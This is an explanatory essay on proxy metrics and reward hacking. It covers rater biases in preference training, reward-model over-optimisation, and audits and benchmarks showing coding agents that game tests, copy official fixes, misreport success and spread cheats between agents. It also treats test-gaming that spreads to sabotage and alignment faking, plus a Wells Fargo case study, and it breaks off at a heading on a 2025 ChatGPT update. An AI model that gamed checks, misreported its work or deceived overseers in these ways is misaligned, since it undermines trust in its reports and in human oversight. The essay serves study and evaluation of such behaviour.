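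Formatting is another easy way to raise a score. In 2024 Xuanchang Zhang and colleagues reported that human raters, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured features such as lists, bold text, links and emojis. When they added biased comparisons amounting to less than 1% of a reward model's training data, the model developed a significant formatting bias, which both best-of-n sampling and further preference training exploited. Because the researchers planted this bias, the experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to biased data but doesn't measure how biased ordinary data are. It also suggests that the problem is hard to avoid because turning a paragraph into a list is easier than improving its content.

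### Confident tone

An answer that sounds certain may seem more accurate. In 2023 Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive answers and asked people to mark the errors. People noticed fewer factual errors in the more assertive answers. The study also offered preliminary evidence that preference training makes models more assertive.

In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues examined the training data and found that raters tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty. When they asked language models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The raters may not have caused this overconfidence, since models also learn to sound confident from ordinary text. But a reward model trained on such ratings gives chatbots little reward for expressing uncertainty.

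Because of their biases towards length and polish, people can miss errors even in subjects they know. In a 2024 study, Samia Kabir and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions and found that 52% contained incorrect information and 77% were wordy. Participants still preferred ChatGPT's answers to human ones 35% of the time, partly because the answers seemed thorough and well written, and they overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. A rater who made the same mistakes in preference training would teach the reward model to reward incorrect answers.

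### Typical text and lost variety

People often find familiar, predictable text easier to read, and may prefer it for that reason. In 2025 Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues described this typicality bias with the formula

reward = true quality + α × log(starting probability of the answer).

To estimate α, researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and checked whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. Raters did favour the more typical answer, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model was used to measure typicality.

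Putting this reward into the formula for the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β).

Suppose a model produces two equally good jokes, one 80% of the time and the other 20%. If α and β are equal, the exponent is 2, and the share of the more common joke rises to 94%. If α is five times β, the exponent is 6, and the raters' preference reduces the less common joke to about one in 4,000, although nobody thought it was worse.

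Equally correct answers may differ in quality, so part of α could reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing. Training can also reduce variety without any typicality bias, because it favours the highest-scoring answers. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues found that preference training made outputs much less varied than training on example answers alone. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He reported the same year that people wrote more similar essays with a preference-trained model than without help. A model without preference training did not have this effect.

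The standard comparison also gives raters no way to express a preference for variety, because each rater chooses between two answers and variety can only be judged across many. The proxy therefore omits variety, just as the proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of a content platform omits the community's well-being.

### Raters under stress

All these biases could be stable traits of the raters, but a rater's judgement may also vary with working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that long periods of stressful or distressing work change what raters prefer. In particular, raters might come to favour emotionally intense answers that quickly validate the user's feelings.

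Random mistakes by tired raters would mostly cancel out in a large dataset, but a shared bias would not. Suppose rested raters choose the more validating of two equally good answers 50% of the time, and distressed raters choose it 70% of the time. If distressed raters make 40% of the judgements, the more validating answer wins 58% of the time overall. Training at β = 0.1 with a bias of that size would raise a behaviour's share from 10% to about 74%. Companies often check quality by measuring how much raters agree, but raters who work under the same conditions may agree because they share a bias.

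The paper contains no data on whether this happens. It offers a hypothesis, five testable predictions, and plans for an audit and a pilot study. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain concerns people who label harmful content, not those who compare chatbot answers. Some workers may do both jobs, in which case the strain could affect preference data, but outsiders rarely have records of raters' shifts and earlier tasks.

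### When more reward means worse answers

Preference training can also go wrong without any single identifiable bias. Researchers use the term over-optimisation for cases where real quality falls while the reward keeps rising. Measuring this with people is expensive because each measurement of quality needs many human judgements.

To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

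The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With k as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

- k(a − bk) for best-of-n sampling
- k(a − b log k) for reinforcement learning.

Here a describes how fast quality rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, when it picks the best of about 1,400 answers. Using more computing power to pick from 60,000 answers lowers the score slightly, to 1.16.

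Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted results for n up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so quality fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing.

If the proxy's errors had been normal and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising, as learning did in the prizewinning schools example. Gao and colleagues think the score fell mainly because the model gave answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For instance, longer answers might be better within that data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it when answers are far too long. They had seen models produce such answers in other experiments.

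Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning also fits this method when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Smaller models relied more than larger ones on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length was only one of the problems.

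It remains unclear whether larger language models over-optimise less. Gao and colleagues found little difference between models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that, under direct training, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. Each comparison covers only two model sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

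### A newer test with a larger gold model

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and came from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test questions and measured how high the gold score could go as they strengthened the selection.

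In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. A developer who allows more divergence without collecting more data soon stops gaining, and one who collects more data without allowing more divergence cannot use it. With the best possible proxy the gain levels off, but with an ordinary one it may fall.

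The highest gold score grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so that test barely separates the two. The experiments with larger proxies favoured the square root somewhat more clearly. The pattern also held roughly when random noise changed about a third of the labels. More data of the same kind therefore seems to be a slow way to make a reward model safer to optimise.

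Neither this study nor the original can show how well the trained models serve people, because the gold score is itself a proxy. Suppose the gold model, like many human raters, gives half a point too much for agreement. The smaller reward model will learn this bias from its labels, and both scores will rise as the chatbot becomes more sycophantic, which the experiment would record as an improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup misses any gap between the labels and what people really want. They add that reward models may make similar mistakes, which would make a proxy look more accurate than it is.

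The curves are therefore good evidence that optimising an imperfect copy eventually stops improving the original, but they can't be used to estimate reliably when a particular chatbot will start to get worse for its users. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

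### Answers that persuade without being right

If the questions have known answers, a study with real people can measure the gap between approval and correctness that a synthetic gold score misses. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models on two tasks, before and after preference training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

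The reading task used two reward models, a general one trained on people's choices between chatbots and one trained on judgements of arguments about such stories. For programming, the reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

The researchers recruited 35 people for the reading task and 10 students for the programming task, and paid them more for correct judgements. Participants had three minutes to judge each answer about a story and ten minutes to judge each program. A false positive is a wrong answer that a participant accepted as right.

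| Task | Change in approval (points) | People's error rate, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

People approved of more answers after the training, but the models were barely more accurate. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead, but on the reading task the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task they wrote code that was harder to read, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

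A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, raises serious doubts about what caused this. The training code had cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to fewer than 500. In about 86–88% of cases, what remained did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could not tell which answer was right and could judge only how good the argument sounded. When they reran roughly the original setup, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. Their trained models had also learned to choose a single option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

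Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and asked the language model to reason before answering. Training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they brought back the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little but did not hack the reward. The original result therefore depended on the older model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

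Chandna and colleagues replicated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They found a milder version of the same fault in the programming task, where the code shortened about a third of the problems. The original study's first author told them that the reward model was given only part of the story to match earlier research, in which human judges also could not read the whole story. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other sources of information and that the 2024 paper does not mention the restriction.

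The human results still show that training can make wrong answers more convincing to people who are trying to catch them, but they do not show that preference training normally does this. In the reading task, the language model usually could not find the right answer, so a more persuasive argument was almost the only way to earn more reward. The multitask model predicts the same of a teacher who can improve only the part of the job that the bonus measures. Once the language model could read the story, being right also helped it persuade, and training improved both accuracy and persuasiveness.

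## AI systems scored by automatic tests and public rankings

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so AI developers often use automatic checks instead when a computer can check the answer. To train a coding model, they run its programs against a set of tests and reward it when a program passes. They also compare models by the share of tasks each one passes in a standard set, called a benchmark. A confident tone doesn't affect the results of these tests, but they are still proxies, because a program can pass them all and be wrong.

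### Passing tests without solving the task

Suppose a developer asks for a function that tells whether a number is prime, and tests it on 7, 9 and 11. A function that stores the right answers for those three numbers and returns "not prime" for everything else will pass, although it is wrong about 13. An AI agent, a model that can open files and run commands, may also be able to pass by changing the tests or by finding and copying somebody else's solution.

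Copying is easiest on benchmarks that use real bugs from public software, because programmers have already published the fixes. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a training run at their company, Poolside, in which the model's score on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, jumped by 20% over a weekend. The new score of about 64% would have put the model first on the public leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. No other benchmark showed a similar jump, and the team soon found that the task files included the software's full history. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) adds that all four benchmarks it used for coding agents had weaknesses of this kind, and that some public leaderboard results showed signs of cheating.

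A model that finds such a leak during training earns the reward by copying and learns to do it again. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes copying published fixes as a recurring failure in training coding agents. Automatic checks in mathematics have a similar weakness. They reward a correct final answer even if the model guessed it and made up the reasoning, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out.

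### Tasks with no honest solution

It is hard to tell from a score how often a model takes shortcuts. To measure this, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, made tasks impossible by altering the tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a function to report that 7 is not prime. In the main experiments, they told each model to follow the instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests were wrong. Any pass therefore broke the rules, so nobody had to judge the model's intentions.

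OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks that involved large software projects, but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way. In a second version, where the tests also contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% of the large-project tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%.

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% under the strictest. The loosest version told the model both to follow the specification and to pass every test. It could not do both, so "cheating" is a harsh word for some of those passes. Passes under the strict instructions are more clearly cheating. The benchmark measures what a model does when it cannot succeed honestly, and cheating may be much rarer on ordinary tasks.

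### What audits of transcripts found

An agent can pass an ordinary task honestly or by cheating, so someone has to read the transcript, the record of what the agent did, to tell which. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the research organisation METR describes how it checked the model o3. It looked for suspiciously high scores on one set of tasks and had another model flag suspicious runs on a second set. People then reviewed the flagged runs.

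METR found that o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on the second set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on the first, where it could see the whole scoring program. The first set was also harder, which may explain part of the difference. Confusion about the task explains little of the reward hacking. After o3 proposed one of these shortcuts, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user wanted, and it answered "no" every time. The true rates may be higher, because when METR tried both detection methods on another model's runs, each missed cases the other found. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), METR later found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of another coding test.

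Scale AI, the company behind SWE-bench Pro, carried out a larger audit. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 runs that had passed tasks on five benchmarks. One language model judged each run, a second challenged the verdict, and a third settled disagreements. A run counted as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited a weakness in a way that bore on its grade. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed on 31, and the automated verdicts matched all 31.

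The table gives the results for SWE-bench Pro. Luo and colleagues counted a task as a violation if any of the model's passing runs on it broke the rules.

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 | 68% |
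| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 | 0% |

Most violations involved finding the official fix in the software's history. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules on 70 tasks that the older GPT-5.1 had passed without a confirmed violation. Newer models therefore also cheat on some tasks that are not too hard for them, perhaps because looking up the answer is quicker.

The sharp fall in the latest models is harder to interpret. Luo and colleagues do not attribute it to better behaviour, because the models did not all have the same access to the internet and the software's history. Some models may have copied the official fix less often because they could not reach it.

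Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that, in tests by the coding-tool company Cursor, Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked the software's history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell sharply. The fall is good evidence that the original score was inflated, because it does not depend on anyone's interpretation of the transcripts.

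Tests hidden from the model do not make such audits unnecessary, because a copied official fix will usually pass them too. Even for cruder shortcuts, such as storing the expected answers, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that hidden tests added little to what a language-model judge could detect.

Serious misconduct appears to be rarer in everyday use than on these benchmarks. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public dataset and the research group's own work, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

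### When learned cheating spreads to other misconduct

A model that learns to game tests may also start to behave badly in unrelated situations. In a 2025 study of production training, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which had learned to game coding tests went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect in Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to exploit them. For comparison, they also trained it on a version of the problems without these weaknesses. They then placed the models in invented scenarios. In one, an AI trading assistant could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. Another language model judged the results.

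Misconduct rose at about the same point in training as test-gaming, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to game the tests. When the training instructions described gaming as acceptable, the model still gamed the tests, but its other behaviour stayed close to that of models that had not learned to game them. The spread from gaming to other misconduct therefore seems to depend on whether the model associates gaming with wrongdoing. The finding about instructions is less secure than the main one, because another group's attempted replication found no benefit from such instructions.

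Jose and Stastny's experiment shows that the effect occurs in models from more than one company. But because they supplied the hints, it cannot show how often a model would discover such shortcuts in ordinary training. A model may also act differently in a real office than in an invented one.

### Copying a colleague's accepted shortcut

Cheating can also spread between agents without further training, much as schools in the earlier example copied successful schools' drilling. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments using tasks from ImpossibleBench. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model.

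A submission counted as cheating if it passed the faulty test by breaking the rules. In most experiments, a program flagged likely cases, and language models checked each one without knowing which condition the agent had been in.

Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams, where each could read the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, with a label showing whether the automatic tests had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted submission that cheated, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

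That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The submissions came from live teammates, so agents were more likely to see a cheat on problems that tempted everyone to cheat. Vaid avoided this in a later experiment by planting the cheats.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

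The effect is still large, but gpt-5.6-luna started from a much higher rate than 4%, probably because the team instructions included a sentence saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

Agents may copy an accepted cheat because they take its acceptance as permission, or simply because it shows them how to pass. The experiments support both explanations. When Vaid added a note that auditors had later overturned the approval, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. The drop suggests that approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated.

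The effect carried over to a second problem in the same conversation, but hardly to a new conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026), a developer's blog post, describes a similar result. Anthropic's coding agent worked 200 times in a project that contained an approved shortcut, and never copied the shortcut but never removed it either. This may not hold for all of Anthropic's models. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' shortcuts far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

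### Publishing the best of many scores

A published score can mislead even without cheating, because companies choose which scores to publish. The website Chatbot Arena ranks models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could test many private versions of their models there and publish only the best result. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release.

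If 27 versions are equally good and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, for the same reason that the winning school's score overstated its pupils' learning. A rival that submits only one version doesn't get this advantage.

The site's operators replied that a company's versions of a model differ in quality, so picking the one with the highest score also helps the company find its best model. This is a reasonable reply, and new votes after release should gradually remove the effect of luck from the score. But users benefit only if the company releases the version that earned the score. Meta advertised Llama 4 with the ranking of an experimental version tuned for conversation, but released a different version for download.

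### Questions the models had already seen

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or their answers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI helped create in 2024, became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI no longer thought such gains reflected real improvement.

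To check for contamination, OpenAI used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some tasks, and in some cases the exact official fix. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. One required a setting that was not in the instructions, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the setting from the software's release notes.

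Those problems were nearly impossible because their tests were faulty. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that o3 had often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions did not give, and others checked for features that the instructions did not ask for.

Contamination raises scores, while faulty tests lower them. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, so a model that solved all the sound problems and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. Near that level, further gains increasingly depend on knowing what the tests happen to require. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added, so its findings do not show that most of the earlier progress was false. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

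### Automated judges and fluent failures

Some tasks have no simple test, so developers ask a language model to judge the results. Like human raters, these judges can prefer long, polished answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues examined a benchmark in which an AI judge compared a model's answers with reference answers from GPT-4. GPT-4 itself won 22.9% of the comparisons when asked for shorter answers and 64.3% when asked for longer ones. Because the model was the same each time, this is strong evidence that style alone can change a ranking.

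Judging agents is harder because an agent can describe success without achieving it, for example by confirming a flight after the booking has failed. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's verdicts on customer-service tasks with what the agents had actually done. The model passed 17.3% of the failed runs with standard instructions and 11.5% with instructions refined on examples with known outcomes.

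There were a third fewer mistakes, 6 rather than 9 in 52 failed runs, though Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as many. The difference is small enough to be chance. The study shows that judges give credit for failed runs, but not that polished wording is the cause, because it did not vary the agents' fluency.

One agent in Luo and colleagues' audit had to find a fact in an online article, but the page it opened contained only part of the introduction. The agent still stated that the article confirmed its answer and that it had verified everything, and it received full credit on the benchmark. Luo and colleagues classed the pass as unearned but not as a violation, because they had no evidence that the agent was exploiting the grader.

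### How much of the progress is real

Removing every suspicious pass would understate what a model can do. Only 13 of Claude Fable 5's 49 passes in the table had no confirmed violation. But Claude Opus 4.7 had passed 25 of the other 36 tasks without a confirmed violation, so Fable 5 could probably have solved many of them honestly. The audit puts its honest total somewhere between 13 and 49.

Rerunning tasks without the shortcut gives a better estimate of a model's ability. On one engineering task, three models had each found a description of an industrial robot online instead of working it out from the files provided. Luo and colleagues blocked internet access and gave each model three more attempts. Fable 5 succeeded once, and the other eight attempts failed. The original scores had greatly exaggerated the models' ability.

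People often reply to concerns about inflated scores that models have also made large gains on new and harder tests. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad support this, because the contest sets new problems every year and people mark the proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, after experts had translated the problems into a formal language, and took up to three days on some of them. In 2025, a newer system worked from the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 within the contest's time limit. Neither memorised answers nor a weak automatic test can easily explain that improvement.

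But a new test can have the same weaknesses as the one it replaces. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a harder replacement in February 2026, and within months audits found models copying the answers to many of its tasks. Gains on a harder test are convincing when the models have not seen the questions and cannot look up the answers, and when someone checks the transcripts. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), which tests models on 20 very long software tasks, meets the last condition because it audited all 1,300 runs for cheating. No system passed more than 30% of the tasks on its first attempt, which leaves plenty of room to measure later improvement.

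## Two case reports: Wells Fargo and a 2025 ChatGPT update

Statistics can show that a score rose without progress towards the goal, but they rarely show what the people in charge knew at the time. Investigators, reporters and the companies themselves have described in detail what those people knew in two failures. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users.

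### How a ratio became a quota

From 1998, Wells Fargo built its branch business around cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. To show investors that this worked, it published a cross-sell ratio, the average number of products per household. The ratio was a reasonable proxy as long as customers took products because they needed them.

The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank accepted as true when it settled with prosecutors in 2020, describes how the strategy turned into quotas. The branch division's leaders raised the sales targets nearly every year until 2013. By about 2010, many people in the division thought staff could not meet the targets by selling products customers wanted. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the independent directors of Wells Fargo's board found that the targets were known internally as "50/50 plans",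 because leaders expected only half the regions to reach them. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

Each target also built on the previous year's sales, including the worthless ones. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 products that customers want and 100 that they don't. A 10% growth target requires 1,210 sales the next year. If customers still want only 1,000, staff need 210 unwanted sales to reach it, and 331 the year after.

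Some employees talked customers into accounts they would never use, while others forged signatures or opened accounts without asking. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

The bank did measure quality, but staff gamed those measures too. It tracked the funding rate, the share of new accounts that received more than a token deposit, so some employees moved a customer's money into the new account to make it look genuine. It also surveyed customers, so some employees entered false phone numbers to stop surveyors from reaching unhappy ones. The head of the Arizona region told a manager to stay just above the minimum funding rate of 87.5%, because aiming for 100% would mean missing sales. Even so, the fall in the funding rate from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 was a useful warning.

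### Warnings and the 1% figure

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The bank fired a group of employees at a Colorado branch for gaming sales | A task force introduced training and more checks |
| 2004 | Internal investigators projected 680 gaming cases, up from 63 in 2000, and suggested reducing or scrapping sales goals | The recipients apparently did not pass the suggestion further up |
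| 2012 | Regional leaders complained that the goals led to worthless accounts and misconduct | The division lowered the next year's goals slightly, but they remained out of reach |
| 2013 | The *Los Angeles Times* reported firings, forged signatures and unauthorised credit cards | The division lowered its goals again and increased monitoring |
| 2015 | The city of Los Angeles sued the bank | The bank kept its sales goals until the following year |

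The bank was firing about 1% of the division's employees each year for sales misconduct. John Stumpf, the chief executive, asked for the figure in late 2013. He and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the division, took it as good news because it seemed to mean that the other 99% behaved well. The division's head of planning found it "mind boggling" that the number was so low. In May 2015 Stumpf wrote to a colleague that the problem was "not systemic".

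But the number of firings depends on how many offenders the bank catches. If it catches one in ten, firing 1% of staff means 10% are breaking the rules. The bank also fired different people each year, so the total kept growing.

Tolstedt blamed employee misconduct rather than badly designed incentives when she spoke to the board, according to American Banker's *Six takeaways from Wells Fargo's report on its sales scandal*. The directors learned that the bank had fired about 5,300 people since 2011 only from settlements with regulators in September 2016. Internal auditors had offered little challenge. In 2012 they concluded that the pay plans balanced sales against service and quality, but they had mainly read the plans and had not interviewed bankers about how the plans worked in practice.

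### What the bank told investors

In 2013 the cross-sell ratio rose by 0.11, and the bank announced a record. According to the Department of Justice, 0.04 of that 0.11 came from adding an existing product, international money transfers, to the calculation without telling investors. The rest came from products that nobody had used for at least a year.

The bank later began to describe the ratio as counting products that customers "used". But according to *In the Matter of John G. Stumpf* (2020), by the US financial markets regulator, the SEC, Tolstedt's team showed Stumpf in January 2016 that a reported ratio of 6.13 would be 5.17 if it counted only products in active use. Executives considered publishing the lower figure but dropped the idea, partly because they feared questions about past sales practices. That August the bank instead narrowed its definition of a household, which raised the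 ratio for February 2016 from 6.09 to 6.28.

Unauthorised accounts may explain only a small part of the gap between 6.13 and 5.17. When consultants to the directors excluded all the unfunded accounts they could identify, suspected cases of faked funding and possibly unauthorised credit cards, the ratio fell by at most 0.04 in any quarter. They did not exclude suspect debit cards, the largest product category, so the true effect could be bigger. But many customers had agreed to products they never used, and these would have stayed in the ratio even if the bank had stopped every forgery.

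In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fined Wells Fargo $100 million. The CFPB's *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* reports that more than two million accounts may have been unauthorised, and that the bank also had to pay $35 million to another regulator and $50 million to Los Angeles. The bank then abolished its sales goals. Stumpf resigned in October, lost about $69 million in pay and later paid a $2.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The 2020 settlement cost the bank $3 billion. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination.

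### Confusion, coercion or fraud

In a 2019 *Harvard Business Review* article, Michael Harris and Bill Tayler explain the scandal as surrogation, or mistaking the measure for the goal. They argue that the bank's real strategy was to build long-term relationships and that cross-selling was only its metric. Their evidence is a sentence from an earnings report for the third quarter of 2016, when the scandal was already public. But the bank had earlier told investors that cross-selling was its "primary strategy". Even if cross-selling was the strategy, surrogation could still have happened if managers came to treat the number of products as proof that they were meeting customers' needs.

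That does not explain the behaviour in the branches. An employee who forges a customer's signature and then changes the phone number so that the customer won't find out knows that the customer doesn't want the account.

Coercion explains the misconduct in Wells Fargo's branches better than bonuses do. Lawyers for the directors reviewed 1,341 cases of employees who had been fired or had resigned, and these employees often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses. Blaming pressure may be easier than admitting to greed, but investigators in 2004 had also concluded that staff cheated because they feared losing their jobs. Allegations of misconduct rose from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, then fell as the growth in sales goals slowed. That timing is consistent with coercion, though the bank was also tightening its controls, which may have contributed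 to the fall.

Much of what employees did was fraud, and the statements to investors were misleading. But individual dishonesty alone cannot explain why thousands of employees in many regions broke the rules in similar ways.

Surrogation is most plausible at the top of the bank. Stumpf privately insisted that the bank did "such a good job in this area", which suggests that he believed the numbers, although he also had reasons to want to believe them. Tolstedt is harder to judge because in 2004 she warned him that relying on one metric would produce "low value, unfunded bad cross sell", so she understood then that the ratio differed from good service. She may have lost sight of this later or knowingly accepted such sales. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed for the directors' investigation, and her lawyers rejected its findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail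 executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal*.

### Are metrics or managers to blame?

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, MIT researcher Michael Schrage blames the Wells Fargo scandal on the bank's leaders rather than on measurement itself. He argues that they turned a useful number into a target with rewards and punishments, and chose not to measure how the target affected customers. He adds that experienced judgement, the usual alternative to metrics, often performs worse than standardised models.

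Schrage is right that the bank could have used numbers to find the problem. Its leaders had access to the funding rate, the count of gaming cases and the ratio of products in use, all of which showed signs of it. But comparing metrics to scales understates the part metrics played, because the bank used them to rank employees against their colleagues every day. Harris and Tayler point out that the bank could not have run its sales incentives without tracking sales so closely. The tracking made the pressure on employees possible, even though managers decided how to use it.

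Schrage's examples of success also call for caution. He praises the Houston Astros baseball team's use of data, but in January 2020 the league found that the team had cheated by stealing opponents' signs in 2017, the year it won the championship.

The two sides disagree less about what to do. Harris and Tayler want companies to keep using metrics and recommend using several at once. Schrage agrees with that advice but sees it as a reason to hold managers responsible.

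### A ChatGPT update that users preferred

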